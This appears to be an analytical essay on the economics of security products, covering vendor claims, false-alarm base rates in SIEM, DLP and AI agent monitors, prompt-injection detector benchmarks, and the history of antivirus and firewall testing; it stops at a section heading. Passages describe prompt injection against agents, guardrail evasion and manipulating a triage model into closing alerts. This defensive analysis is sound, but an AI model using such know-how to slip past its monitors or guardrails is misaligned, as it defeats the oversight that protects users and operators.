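In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson applied Akerlof's argument to security products. He added that the people who choose a product are often not the ones who suffer when it fails. Managers knowingly buy inferior products from big-name suppliers, he wrote, to lower their chance of being fired if something goes wrong. He also thought that vendors had good reason to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" when early customers would find it expensive to switch later.

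Akerlof expected such markets to develop remedies, including guarantees, brand names and certification. These work better for cars than for security products, because the owner of a bad car finds out within months and complains, while a security customer may never learn that the product is bad. Guarantees for security products also tend to promise little. Norton has offered to refund the subscription if its technicians cannot remove a virus, but the refund does not cover lost files. Debate Security found that insurers were backing product warranties based on vendors' marketing material, and *Cyber warranties* (2020) concluded that options for shifting the risk "offer hope, but little more".

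The simple model wrongly predicts falling prices and shrinking trade. Debate Security put the growth in cybersecurity spending at 58 percent over five years, even though 90 percent of its interviewees thought the technology wasn't effective enough. More frequent attacks could explain some of this growth, since they make even a poor product worth more. Buyers may also be paying for something other than protection.

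### Grigg's silver bullets

Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, argues that sellers don't know which products work either. He starts with a simple calculation of what a product is worth. If an attack would cost C and has probability p, the expected loss is C × p. A product that reduces the cost by a share S and the probability by a share s is worth C × p × (S + s − S × s). For example, if an attack would cost $1 million and has a 10 percent probability each year, a product that cuts the cost by 20 percent and the probability by 50 percent is worth $60,000 a year.

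Companies don't do this calculation because nobody can give them values for S and s. Grigg compares the problem to testing a burglar alarm. The maker can check that the alarm beeps, but to learn whether it prevents burglaries, the maker would have to hire burglars who are competent, honest about their results and typical of the burglars it will face. Real attackers also study the defence and look for gaps, so a result from last year may not hold this year.

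When buyers cannot judge how well a product protects against attacks, Grigg thinks they mostly choose products that will protect them from blame. After a bank suffers a public breach, its rivals reassure their own customers by naming a product that they have and the victim lacked. If three banks each own a different product, any of them could be singled out this way, so each buys the other two products. The three products become "best practice". A bank then risks being singled out after a breach if it tries a fourth product or drops one of the three, even one that everyone suspects is useless. Grigg calls the products in such a market silver bullets.

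Herding would explain why companies keep buying products they distrust, but it may not produce a single standard set. When Grigg, who blogs as iang (2006), posted an early draft, a commenter objected that companies could form more than one herd. Hospitals, for example, may copy other hospitals and ignore what banks do.

The two models call for different remedies. If vendors know which products are poor, requiring them to publish their test results would help buyers at once. If vendors don't know, they have little to publish, and someone must first find out which products are poor.

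Grigg suggests asking vendors what they would most like to take from a competitor. Choosing its customer list would support his model. Choosing its database of threats would count against it, because the vendor must think it could learn something about protection. Vendors' internal records would be better evidence. Akerlof's model would be supported if vendors' private tests predict which customers later suffer breaches, and Grigg's if they predict nothing. Surveys of buyers can't show which model is right, because both assume that buyers are ignorant. Forrester, in research for Microsoft and RSA, found that nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, however many incidents it had suffered. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), a post on Grigg's blog, concedes that this finding doesn't distinguish between the two models.

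Whether sellers know how well their products work may depend on the product. Grigg contrasts Barings, a bank that looked secure until a single breach destroyed it, with Visa, which loses a small percentage to fraud every year. Visa can measure whether a new filter helps because fraud never stops. By the same reasoning, the maker of a spam filter probably knows how well it works, while a company selling protection against rare, targeted intrusions probably doesn't know this about its product.

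### What security chiefs said in 2020

The Debate Security study is the most detailed account of how large organisations choose security products. Joseph Hubback, an independent consultant, interviewed more than 100 people between April and September 2020. About half were chief information security officers, and the others included vendors, executives, testers and regulators. None had a standard definition of an effective product, and many said they had never thought about it.

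One chief technology officer estimated that 80 percent of organisations don't really investigate whether a tool works, because they only need it to satisfy a compliance rule. Another 19 percent ask questions and check logs, and 1 percent run a full set of tests. Hubback asked some other interviewees about these figures and they broadly agreed, but the figures are still one person's guess. More than half of the security chiefs said they relied on advice from peers, most of whom presumably hadn't tested the product either.

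The cost of testing explains much of this. One telecommunications company spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on each detailed set of tests. In the worked example, a good product worth 100 to the buyer creates 30 of value, so a test that costs more than the product can never pay for itself. Secure government agencies pay for deep inspection, and Hubback reports that they end up with fewer and more effective products. If he is right, buyers can pay to get some of the missing knowledge, which puts many security products somewhere between Akerlof's model and Grigg's.

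Vendors spend heavily on persuasion. Debate Security cites an analysis by Peter Cohen, which found that six large security companies spent 41 percent of their revenue on sales and marketing in 2016–17, compared with 19 percent at Cisco and 17 percent at Microsoft. The comparison is a little unfair, since fast-growing companies usually spend more on sales. Check Point, an older and very profitable firewall company, spent 24 percent.

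The study has serious limits. Garrison Technology, which paid for Hubback's time, sells security products to government agencies with strict requirements and would gain if more buyers tested thoroughly. Hubback chose the interviewees for their expertise. After asking open questions, he suggested the economic explanation to them. Everyone who saw a problem with the technology agreed with that explanation, but people often agree with a plausible suggestion. Security chiefs also have a motive to blame products for breaches that their employers might blame on them. The interviews are good evidence of how these organisations buy, but they cannot establish how well any product works.

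### Three generations of promises

Antivirus vendors promised complete protection long after Cohen had proved perfect virus detection impossible. McAfee, for example, called its suite Total Protection. In May 2014 Brian Dye, Symantec's senior vice president for information security, told The Wall Street Journal that antivirus "is dead". According to The Independent's *'Antivirus is dead' says maker of Norton software suite*, he said Symantec's software caught 45 percent of cyberattacks. PBS noted that Symantec still got 40 percent of its revenue from antivirus.

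Dye's figure was an estimate covering attacks of all kinds, including many that antivirus was never built to stop. Symantec was also moving into services for dealing with intruders after they got in, so the admission helped advertise those services. *No, anti-virus software isn't dead (yet)* (Hackett, 2014) reports that most specialists agreed antivirus had lost its primacy seven or eight years earlier. Home users who had renewed their subscriptions in those years knew much less than Symantec did, which is closer to Akerlof's model than to Grigg's.

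Vendors of network security made similar promises. TaoSecurity's *Deflect Silver Bullets* (2007) reproduces a 2003 picture from the customer magazine of Internet Security Systems. In it, the company's chief executive holds up a silver bullet to announce a product for blocking intrusions.

Around 2016, a new group of companies said machine learning had made signature-based antivirus obsolete. Cylance, the best known of them, advertised detection rates of about 99 percent. In 2017, Sean Gallagher of Ars Technica reported that an engineer comparing products had tested them on 48 malware samples supplied by Cylance. Cylance's product flagged all 48, while its rivals flagged most. The engineer later found that seven of the files weren't malware, so a product lost points for correctly ignoring them. Cylance said it altered known malware to imitate new variants, a process that can break a file.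 In 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber got known malware past Cylance's model by adding text from a computer game to the files. Machine learning was still a useful advance, and the older vendors used it too.

Vendors of data loss prevention (DLP) software sold it as a defence against malicious insiders. But an employee determined to steal a customer list can photograph the screen or encrypt the file before sending it, and the software will usually miss both. It was better at catching honest mistakes, which was worth paying for but less exciting to advertise.

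### What regulators have done about false claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that advertise deceptively. In 2010 LifeLock, which sold protection against identity theft, agreed to pay $12 million to settle charges by the FTC and 35 states that it had made false claims. Five years later it paid $100 million to settle charges that it had violated the first settlement. The company survived both cases, and Symantec bought it in 2017 for $2.3 billion.

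More recent cases concern products that use AI. In November 2024 the FTC accused Evolv Technologies of exaggerating how well its scanners could detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings. Many schools had bought the scanners, and in October 2022 one missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another student. The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts, but it imposed no fine.

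In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The agency said independent testing found it 53 percent accurate on general text, barely better than chance, and that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing. A company that advertises an accuracy figure without testing it on the kind of text its customers will submit is more like Grigg's seller, who does not know the product's quality, than Akerlof's, who does.

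These cases took years, and they are easiest to bring when a company has made a claim specific enough to disprove. Investigators can check "98 percent accurate" against a set of documents, but they would struggle to check a promise of "visibility" or "control". Enforcement may therefore push careful vendors to use vaguer language instead of improving their products.

### Claims for AI agent security

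Palo Alto Networks' *What's shaping the AI agent security market in 2026* (2026) observes that almost every security vendor now claims to have a solution for AI agents. In the same article, Palo Alto Networks makes its own claim that controls on identity and privileges let organisations "maintain continuous control over agentic AI". Such controls limit what an agent can reach, but *A Loud Floor and a Quiet Gap* (Montenegro and Ashley, 2026) points out that they don't establish whether a permitted action is the right one. For example, an agent with permission to pay invoices can still pay a fraudulent one.

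Makers often claim less in their documentation than in their advertising. In August 2025 Amazon Web Services (AWS) released Automated Reasoning checks, a guardrail that compares a model's answers with rules drawn from the customer's policies, and advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy". AWS warns in its technical documentation that the checks don't protect against prompt injection. The 99 percent figure refers to a different task, but a manager who knows only that the company has bought a 99 percent accurate guardrail could easily assume it also stops prompt injection.

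Product names can mislead buyers too. Forrester's *RSAC 2026* (2026) reports that nearly every vendor of security operations software was talking about an "agentic SOC", a security operations centre in which AI agents investigate alerts. Forrester found that the way the phrase was used no longer matched Forrester's definition of "agentic". These products use agents to do security work and don't necessarily protect a customer's other agents, but buyers can easily confuse them with products that do, because both are called "agentic".

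Andy Ellis, a former chief security officer of the internet company Akamai, surveyed the exhibition at Black Hat, a large security conference, in August 2026. Schneier on Security's *Black Hat State of Security Vendors* (2026) quotes his main findings. Nearly half the booths didn't mention AI or agents in their taglines, but in several fields, including identity and data security, almost every vendor led with AI. Ellis sorted the products into tools that report how bad things are, tools that stop attackers and tools that prevent problems from arising. He found the reporting tools "frustratingly plentiful".

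Part of the reason may be that reports are easier to sell, as CASB vendors found with their lists of cloud services. A customer can check a few entries on a list but can't see an attack that a product prevented. One reader of the blog suggested that a long list of problems also helps a security chief ask for a bigger budget. However, Ellis's survey is better evidence of vendors' slogans than of their products. According to another reader, he covered 450 booths in about a dozen hours, which is less than two minutes for each.

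At the same exhibition, Montenegro and Ashley of the research firm Futurum counted more than 50 vendors of some kind of agentic SOC. They found that exhibitors used "agent" for everything from a coding assistant to a feature inside an office application. Investors put more than $700 million into start-ups in the field that week. Trace3's *Signals in Startup City* (2026) described the start-ups' messages as already "remarkably homogeneous", as Akerlof's model would predict if good and poor makers can make the same claims. These problems are not unique to AI. In 2007, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote on Schneier on Security that the thousands of security products then on sale were "some good, more lousy, many difficult even to describe".

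### What buyers can find out

Montenegro and Ashley think the 2026 exhibition was more than marketing. In their view, the capabilities are real and the controls, especially those for coding agents, are overdue. Young products also improve. DEC sold its first firewall before anyone had written a manual, and a buyer who waited for a finished product would have spent those years without a firewall.

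Buyers can also run trials. A few weeks' use will show whether a guardrail slows people down, how often it blocks harmless work and whether it covers the tools that the company's agents use. A trial is less useful for judging how well the guardrail stops attacks, particularly if the vendor supplies the attacks, as Cylance did. SecureIQLab's *RSA 2026* (2026) advises buyers to ask for the failure cases instead of the demonstration. SecureIQLab sells testing, but buyers can follow this advice without buying any.

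Trials may be more informative for AI agents than they were for earlier products. A company can set up a copy of its agent with a fake mailbox, send it thousands of emails with hidden instructions and count how many it obeys. Grigg's test of hiring a burglar is now cheap to run, although the test attacks still have to be as persistent and inventive as real ones. Permission controls are even easier to check. If an agent shouldn't be able to edit a calendar, someone can tell it to edit one and see what happens. The lemons problem is therefore worst for guardrails and monitoring, which depend on recognising an attack.

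Some companies disclose the limits of their defences. When Anthropic introduced a browser agent in August 2025, it reported that prompt injections in its tests succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without its new defences and 11.2 percent with them. That December, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved. Meta warns in its documentation for Prompt Guard 2, a free guardrail model, that attackers may find ways to get past it. All three companies own platforms or give the guardrail away, so they have less to lose from candour than a start-up whose only product is a filter.

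Even so, when a few companies publish their figures, the others look worse for staying silent, and a buyer can now ask any vendor for its own figure. The buyer should also ask which attacks the vendor used and how much harmless work the product blocked in the same test, because a filter can stop every attack by blocking everything.

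## What false alarms did to SIEM and DLP, and what they will do to agent monitoring

A detector that catches 99 percent of attacks and wrongly flags only one harmless event in a thousand can still be nearly useless. Harmless events outnumber attacks by so much that almost all of its alerts may be false. People who ignore this when they judge a detector commit the base-rate fallacy.

### How rare attacks swamp a good detector

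Three numbers determine what share of alerts is real. The base rate, b, is the share of events that are hostile. The detection rate, d, is the share of hostile events that the detector flags. The false positive rate, f, is the share of harmless events that it flags by mistake. Real alerts make up b × d of all events and false alerts make up (1 − b) × f, so the share of alerts that are real is

b × d ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

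The table applies this to a SIEM and to a product that monitors an agent's tool calls. The inputs are invented but not extreme.

| | SIEM | Agent monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Events a day | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Hostile events | 10 | 5 |
| Detection rate | 99% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Real alerts | about 10 | about 5 |
| All alerts | about 1,010 | about 2,505 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1.0% | 0.2% |

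If an analyst needs five minutes for each alert, the SIEM creates 84 hours of work a day and the agent monitor creates 209, enough to fill a full shift for 26 people. The vendor could truthfully advertise the agent monitor as 99.5 percent accurate even though 99.8 percent of its alerts are false. A better detection rate would hardly help, because catching every attack would add only one real alert every four days. For half its alerts to be real, the monitor's false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001 percent, or one false alert per 100,000 harmless calls.

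Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) calculates what share of alarms would be real at a small site with a few dozen computers and a million log records a day. It assumes two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2 percent would be. Axelsson thought most people would lose faith in a detector by the time half its alarms were false. He based this on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, because nobody had run such experiments on security staff.

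In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), volunteers at an American university sorted simulated alarms about suspicious logins. Half the alarms were false for one group and 86 percent for the other. The second group caught about the same share of the real alarms but took 40 percent longer. A third of the alarms it escalated were real, compared with 80 percent for the first group. Much of that difference comes from the base rate, since both groups made the right decision about three quarters of the time. Each session lasted about an hour, so the experiment can't show what months of false alarms do to people.

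*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) analysed 115 million network alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The centre's nine security staff faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, although software handled some of these from 2020. Only 0.01 percent of the alerts were related to a successful attack. The centre's network is unusually open to outsiders, so an ordinary company might see fewer alerts.

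Almost half of those alerts were "benign triggers", where the rule correctly matched an event that the organisation had good reason to allow. For example, a rule may flag an outdated version of Java that an old but essential program still needs. A more accurate detector wouldn't remove such alerts, because recognising them as benign requires someone to know why the old program is there.

### Gartner's verdict on intrusion detection

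In June 2003 Gartner declared intrusion detection systems a market failure, predicted they would be obsolete by 2005 and told customers to buy good firewalls instead. *Gartner: Intrusion Detection Systems a Bust* (Bekker, 2003) lists four complaints: false positives and missed attacks, the burden of monitoring, the effort of responding to incidents, and an inability to keep up with fast networks. Richard Stiennon, the analyst behind the verdict, now keeps a list of AI security vendors.

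Vendors were furious. Martin Roesch, who wrote the popular detector Snort and founded Sourcefire to sell a product based on it, called the advice "ridiculous" (Fisher 2003, *IDS: What Lies Ahead?*). He later conceded to Fisher, in *Snort Author Stands by IDS*, that the complaints about the quality and amount of data were valid. Customers kept buying anyway, and Roesch said that Sourcefire took in more revenue in the second quarter of 2003 than in all of 2002.

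Gartner's advice was less drastic by September. A post on TaoSecurity quotes it telling customers to keep detecting intrusions, but to buy security management products to reduce and correlate the alarms, or to pay an outside company to monitor them. This helped the case for SIEM, since customers were in effect being told to buy a second product to sort the excess alarms from the first. The forecast of obsolescence was wrong, or at least much too early. Gartner's *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems Reviews and Ratings* still listed 52 products in 2026.

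Correlating alerts from two detectors works very well if their mistakes are unrelated, but in practice the mistakes are often related. Suppose the SIEM in the table passes its 1,010 alerts to a second detector with the same error rates. If the two detectors' mistakes were unrelated, the second would keep nearly all of the ten real alerts and only one of the 1,000 false ones, so about nine in ten of the remaining alerts would be real. However, if an administrator runs a legitimate but unusual program at midnight, both detectors may flag it for the same reason.

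### The Target breach and DLP in monitoring mode

In late 2013, thieves stole 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million people from Target, an American retailer. *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a Senate Commerce Committee staff report based largely on press accounts, reconstructs the warnings. Around 28 November, Target's antivirus software detected malicious behaviour on a server. From 30 November, a newer FireEye detector raised urgent alerts each time the thieves installed software to send out the stolen data. The thieves began sending out the data on 2 December. Target learned of the breach from the US Justice Department ten days later.

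Target's security team in Bangalore received the first FireEye alerts and notified headquarters in Minneapolis. The company said its team had judged that the activity "did not warrant immediate follow-up" (*Target says it ignored early signs of data breach*, 2014). The alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate staff thought the team might have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alarms frequently. Forrester's *Target Breach* suggested that the alerts could have been lost among those from Target's other systems. Neither had a count of the other alerts, so alert fatigue is a plausible but unproven explanation. The evidence for it is a little stronger at the retailer Neiman Marcus, where staff dismissed almost 60,000 alarms as false positives, according to *Target ignored its own warning system* (Dissent, 2014).

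FireEye's product could have deleted the malicious software automatically, but Target had switched that function off. Security specialists quoted in Gadgets 360's *Target declined to act on early alerts of cyber breach* (2014) said the vast majority of FireEye's customers did the same, because the function sometimes mistook legitimate data for malware and halted email and web traffic. The security chief of Bombardier Aerospace, another FireEye customer, also said in MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* (2014) that switching it off was normal.

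Companies often made the same choice with DLP, which can block a suspicious email or, in monitoring mode, record it and let it go. Suppose a rule that looks for card numbers also flags some order numbers. In monitoring mode, an analyst spends a few minutes on each mistake, but if the product blocks the email, a customer doesn't get an invoice and the employee who sent it complains. So it made sense to block only clear cases, such as a file with thousands of card numbers, and to monitor the rest. But monitoring prevents a loss only if someone reads the alert in time. Target also had DLP tools, and 11 gigabytes of stolen data still left its network.

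In 2003, Gartner told companies to stop investing in intrusion detection. By June 2014, a Gartner analyst was recommending that they spend less on antivirus and intrusion prevention and more on detecting and responding to attacks, according to Rapid7 (2014), which sold a detection product.

### Tuning, outsourcing and automation

Customers made noisy products bearable partly by tuning them, which means narrowing the rules and adding exceptions for harmless activity. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that network detection rules caused significantly more work if they didn't limit repeated alerts or didn't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Better-designed rules reduced the workload at one security operations centre without reducing coverage.

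Tuning can also hide attacks. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested SIEM rules in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Exceptions learned from normal activity cut false positives from 4,310 a day to 62, while the share of attacks detected fell only from 69 to 60 percent. But the tuned rules detected 22 percent of attacks from ten types that Canale wrote after the tuning, compared with 85 percent of attacks from the earlier types.

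Outsourcing alert review spreads the cost of a night shift over many customers. But it doesn't change the share of alerts that are real, and an outside analyst probably knows less about which odd events are normal for the business.

Automation removes the analyst from some responses. From 2020, the supercomputing centre's software automatically blocked internet addresses connected with certain alerts. A mistaken block of this kind usually does little harm, because one outsider loses a connection and the staff can restore it.

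### When a guardrail stops an agent

One mistaken block can ruin an agent's whole task. Suppose a guardrail wrongly flags 0.5 percent of steps, its errors are independent, and one flagged step ends the task. A harmless task then has about a 10 percent chance of failing if it takes 20 steps, and about a 22 percent chance if it takes 50.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measures false alarms in fifteen prompt-injection detectors. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two public sets of agent tasks: AgentDojo, which includes office work and banking, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. The tool results contained no attacks, so every flag was a mistake. The table shows results for five of the detectors at their default settings and counts a task as stopped if the detector flagged any of the task's tool results.

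| Detector | AgentDojo: results flagged | AgentDojo: tasks stopped | τ-bench: results flagged | τ-bench: tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |

PIGuard flagged results such as the message "Password updated." Tests on ordinary text would not have revealed the problem, because ProtectAI v2 flagged only 1.2 percent of business emails. Buyers of agent guardrails therefore can't rely on figures from chatbots, such as the false positive rates of 0.1 to 2.2 percent that *GuardrailAgent* (2026) gives for four guardrails on harmless prompts.

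The best detectors are much better, but these tests are too small to show whether those detectors are good enough. Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 harmless results, but a detector with a false positive rate of 0.5 percent would have an 18 percent chance of doing the same. On τ-bench, Horizon-Labs flagged 0.7 percent. At that rate, the agent monitor with 500,000 tool calls a day would raise 3,500 false alarms daily.

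False alarm rates vary as widely among guards for web-browsing agents. *WARD* (2026) tested its own guards against two rivals. The rivals flagged 7 and 13 percent of harmless steps and lowered the agent's performance by about 6 and 8 percent. WARD's guards flagged about 0.25 percent, with almost no loss in performance.

Many of the false alarms resemble the benign triggers of network monitoring. *StepGuard* (2026) examined 307 false positives from its own guardrail and found that 44 percent were harmless uses of sensitive tools. An agent that pays invoices has to use the payment tool, and whether a payment is suspicious depends on what the user authorised. *ToolSafe* (2026) found that many guardrails flagged harmless tool calls as unsafe once a prompt injection had appeared earlier in the agent's work. A stranger could stop the agent by sending it an injection, even if the agent ignored it.

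Strict permissions don't depend on detecting attacks, but they can block even more legitimate work. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested rules that mostly let agents read data but not change it. The success rate of prompt injections in fetched content fell from 22.3 to 3.8 percent, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 53.1 to 12.5 percent. In telecommunications, where tasks rarely required the agent to change anything, the share completed stayed at about 75 percent. The right permissions depend heavily on the agent's job, so a vendor can't set them well for every customer in advance.

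Many customers will probably leave agent products in monitoring mode and block only a few dangerous actions, as they did with DLP. This is riskier with agents because they act quickly. Target had two days between the first FireEye alert and the first loss of data, whereas an agent that obeys a hidden instruction may send out a customer list within seconds.

### Approval fatigue

Some agents pause before a risky step and ask the user to approve it. This means a user who wants the task finished judges the alarm, instead of a trained analyst. A tired user will click "approve" because the agent won't continue otherwise, and this lets an attack go ahead just as it would if a tired analyst ignored an alert.

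Research on other alarms suggests that this will be common. *A Controlled Experiment* cites studies in which people told an alarm was right 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time obeyed it at about those rates. When people had too little information to check an alarm, they tended to obey every one or ignore every one, because that was quicker. A request to run an unfamiliar command gives most users little to check. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a user who approves everything is right 99.9 percent of the time and has little reason to stop.

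These studies didn't involve AI agents, so we can't use them to estimate how often users will approve a harmful step. They suggest asking users for approval less often and showing them details they can judge, such as the amount and recipient of a payment.

### What AI triage changes

Language models can now do the first check on an alert, so false alarms take much less time and money to handle than they did with the older products. In Canale's simulation, a model took between one and six seconds per alert and cost between $0.0008 and $0.009. At those prices, checking the agent monitor's 2,505 daily alerts would cost between $2 and $23, whereas an analyst would need 209 hours. A model can also review a blocked step while the agent waits, which human analysts couldn't do at that volume.

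Cheap triage still loses real attacks. The models in Canale's simulation closed about 90 percent of the false alarms, but they also closed every alert for 31 to 44 percent of the detected attacks. If the same rates applied to the agent monitor, the model would discard one or two real attacks each day and leave about 250 false alerts and three real ones. Nearly 99 percent of the remaining alerts would still be false.

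Canale got better results by limiting which alerts the model could close. Fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the model could close others only if it reported at least 90 percent confidence in its verdict. Over three simulated runs, this reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without losing any of the 127 attacks that the earlier stages had detected. In three further runs, the model lost four attacks. An attacker who controls some of the text in an alert may also be able to manipulate the model into closing it. Triage also can't recover attacks that the detectors miss. The full system found about 60 percent of all attacks, but only 17 percent of those from types held out from tuning.

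High accuracy can be misleading here too. In one test in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 sorted 34 of 35 alerts correctly (97 percent), but the one it got wrong was one of only five real attacks. Newer models may do better, but five attacks are too few to show how often any model misses real attacks.

Human analysts also make mistakes. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested twelve employees of a security operations centre on real alarms from their own workplace. The employees judged 83 percent of the cases correctly but could rarely justify their decisions correctly. A model that misses some attacks could therefore still be an improvement, especially if nobody would otherwise read the alerts.

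Analysts' early use of language models was much more modest than letting a model close alerts on its own. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, describes a ten-month study in which 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4, or about seven each per month. They most often wanted help understanding a command.

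A company that takes that step needs to know which alerts the model wrongly closes. In the agent example, the model would close about 2,250 alerts a day, of which perhaps two would be real. An analyst who rechecked 100 of the closed alerts at random would have less than a one in ten chance of finding a real one. The company would learn more by planting known attacks among the alerts and counting how many the model closes, although this measures only the kinds of attack that someone thought to plant.

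## How independent testing arises and where it fails

A company that plants attacks among its own alerts pays for the whole test and learns only about the products it uses. An independent laboratory can run the same attacks against twenty products and publish the results. But few buyers pay for such tests, because each can wait for someone else to buy the report and then ask what it found. Vendors have therefore paid for much of the testing, which gives laboratories a reason to keep them happy.

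Testing also starts late. Vendors had sold antivirus scanners for about six years before researchers had a common list of viruses to test them against. Firewall certification began about five years after DEC delivered its first firewall. Marcus Ranum, who had rebuilt that firewall for sale, gives the reason in an early paper, *On the topic of Firewall Testing*: the number of vendors had grown from about five to about thirty-five, and confused customers wanted an easier way to choose.

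### The WildList, VB100 and ICSA

In July 1993 the antivirus researcher Joe Wells started the WildList, a monthly list of viruses that were infecting real users' computers. Volunteers sent in samples, and a virus joined the main list once two of them had reported it. In a 1999 critique, *The WildList*, Bontchev agreed with Wells that only a small share of the thousands of known viruses caused real infections. Users could learn more from a test on those viruses than from a test on a researcher's collection.

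In 1998, the British magazine Virus Bulletin began giving its VB100 award to products that detected every virus on the main list and flagged no clean files. Tech Support Alert's *VB100* describes later, slightly looser rules, which required 99.5 percent detection and allowed false positives on 0.01 percent of clean files. Developers submitted their own products and advertised the awards. ESET (2010) announced its sixtieth award, from a test that six of nine vendors had passed.

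Antivirus companies were involved in almost every part of this system. Marx and Dessmann (2007) pointed out in *The WildList Is Dead, Long Live the WildList!* that the companies supplied most of the reports, helped pay for the list's upkeep and paid for tests that used it. The list's owner also sold certificates, and could sell more if the test was easy. Marx and Dessmann worked for AV-Test, a rival laboratory, but their statistics came from the published lists, so anyone could check them.

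Firewall vendors paid for their tests too. The National Computer Security Association, later renamed ICSA, began certifying firewalls in the mid-1990s. A vendor paid about $22,000: $9,500 for a year's membership of the testing consortium and $12,500 for the tests. ICSA attacked each firewall from outside and checked whether it blocked the attacks.

Ranum wondered whether such a certificate would be just "a sticker that the vendor paid for". A checklist of known attacks misses the attack invented next week. He preferred to ask a firewall's designers why they thought it worked and then devise tests of their answers, but he knew only five people who could do this well. He later warmed to the simpler approach. *Firewalls* (Alsop, 2000) quotes him as calling ICSA's certificate "orders of magnitude more valuable to real customers" than a European government scheme. Alsop, whose company's firewall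 had passed both ICSA's tests and a more thorough government evaluation, disagreed because ICSA never examined how a vendor designed and built its product. But thorough evaluations could have gaps too. Another member of the mailing list pointed out that one evaluation of Check Point's firewall had left out the graphical interface, which was a large part of the product's appeal.

ICSA's tests improved products. ARN's *Many NT firewalls flunk basic security tests, group says*, from about 1998, reports that only 38 percent of firewalls tested in the past year had passed without a repair, and 6 percent could not pass at all. ICSA's firewall manager blamed vendors' rush to market. If a new attack got through a certified firewall, the vendor had five days to respond before ICSA removed the product from its list. After 20 working days, ICSA would publicly mark it as decertified. McCown (1998), the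 laboratory's manager, wrote in *ICSA* that some vendors had come close to the second deadline, but all had produced a fix in time.

Eleven years later, ICSA Labs reviewed two decades of its tests. Virus Bulletin's *ICSA Labs report reveals testing details* (2009) reports that only 4 percent of products were certified on the first attempt, although the rate for anti-malware products was 27 percent. Verizon's *ICSA Labs Study Finds Majority of Security Products Do Not Perform* adds that 78 percent of the initial failures involved the product's core function. Without the tests, many customers would presumably have bought products with these faults.

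Buyers rarely learned which products had failed. McCown said a "nasty lashup" of contracts and non-disclosure agreements kept him from disclosing how often a product had failed before it passed. In 1998, Microsoft's Proxy Server 2.0 was missing from the list of certified firewalls, although Microsoft was an ICSA member. ICSA would not discuss products that failed, so buyers couldn't tell whether this one had. Microsoft did earn a certificate three years later, and in its *ISA Server Earns ICSA Labs Certification* (2001), an executive said that customers could now know "that their systems are safe and firewall-secure", which is far more than ICSA had tested.

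### Learning the sample by heart

A vendor that knows which attacks a test contains can prepare for those and neglect the rest. In 1999, the WildList had two or three hundred of the more than 43,000 known viruses. Bontchev reports that one major vendor publicly said it would concentrate on the list and treat everything else as secondary. This was partly sensible, because the listed viruses were the ones infecting people's computers. But a scanner's perfect score on a published list reveals little about how it will handle viruses not yet on it.

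By 2007 the list had fallen far behind. It had gained an average of 13 entries a month since 1995, while AV-Test was receiving about 225,000 new malicious files a month. Many of those files were minor variants of one another, so the true gap was smaller, but the list also excluded any program that could not spread by itself. According to one vendor, 83 percent of new malware was Trojan horses, which mostly can't spread by themselves. Each list came out about 40 days after the month it covered, and some testers used a list that was three months old to give vendors time to add whatever they had missed, so those tests mainly showed whether a vendor had done so.

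Vendors could also influence what went on the WildList. A virus called ColdApe sent a taunting email to Virus Bulletin's editor each time it spread, so he knew of hundreds of infected sites within about 15 weeks. None of the list's other volunteers had reported the virus, though some worked for large antivirus companies and many of the victims were those companies' customers. Bontchev suspected that vendors avoided reporting viruses their own products missed.

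The obvious remedy was larger and less predictable tests. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, used more than 100,000 malware samples in its main public test and began checking for false positives in 2008. According to MacSurfer, it also ran commissioned tests of single products, so some of its income came from the companies it judged.

Some vendors then cheated in other ways. In 2015 AV-Comparatives, AV-Test and Virus Bulletin accused the Chinese company Qihoo 360 of submitting a version of its product that used a rival's detection engine, which was off by default in the version ordinary customers got. The laboratories withdrew Qihoo's 2015 certificates, as The Register's *CHEATER! Test labs out AV vendor for using rival's engine* (2015) reported. Qihoo denied the charge and left the laboratories' tests. Days later the laboratories revoked the 2015 awards of Tencent, another Chinese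 company. One tester told The Register (2015) that Tencent's list of programs to skip seemed to change whenever the laboratory changed its tests. The software sent so much data back to Tencent that the laboratory could keep almost nothing secret.

The same problem could affect tests of AI guardrails. Many guardrails run as online services, so the vendor receives every attack a tester sends and can train on it before the next test.

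### Tests that nearly everyone passes

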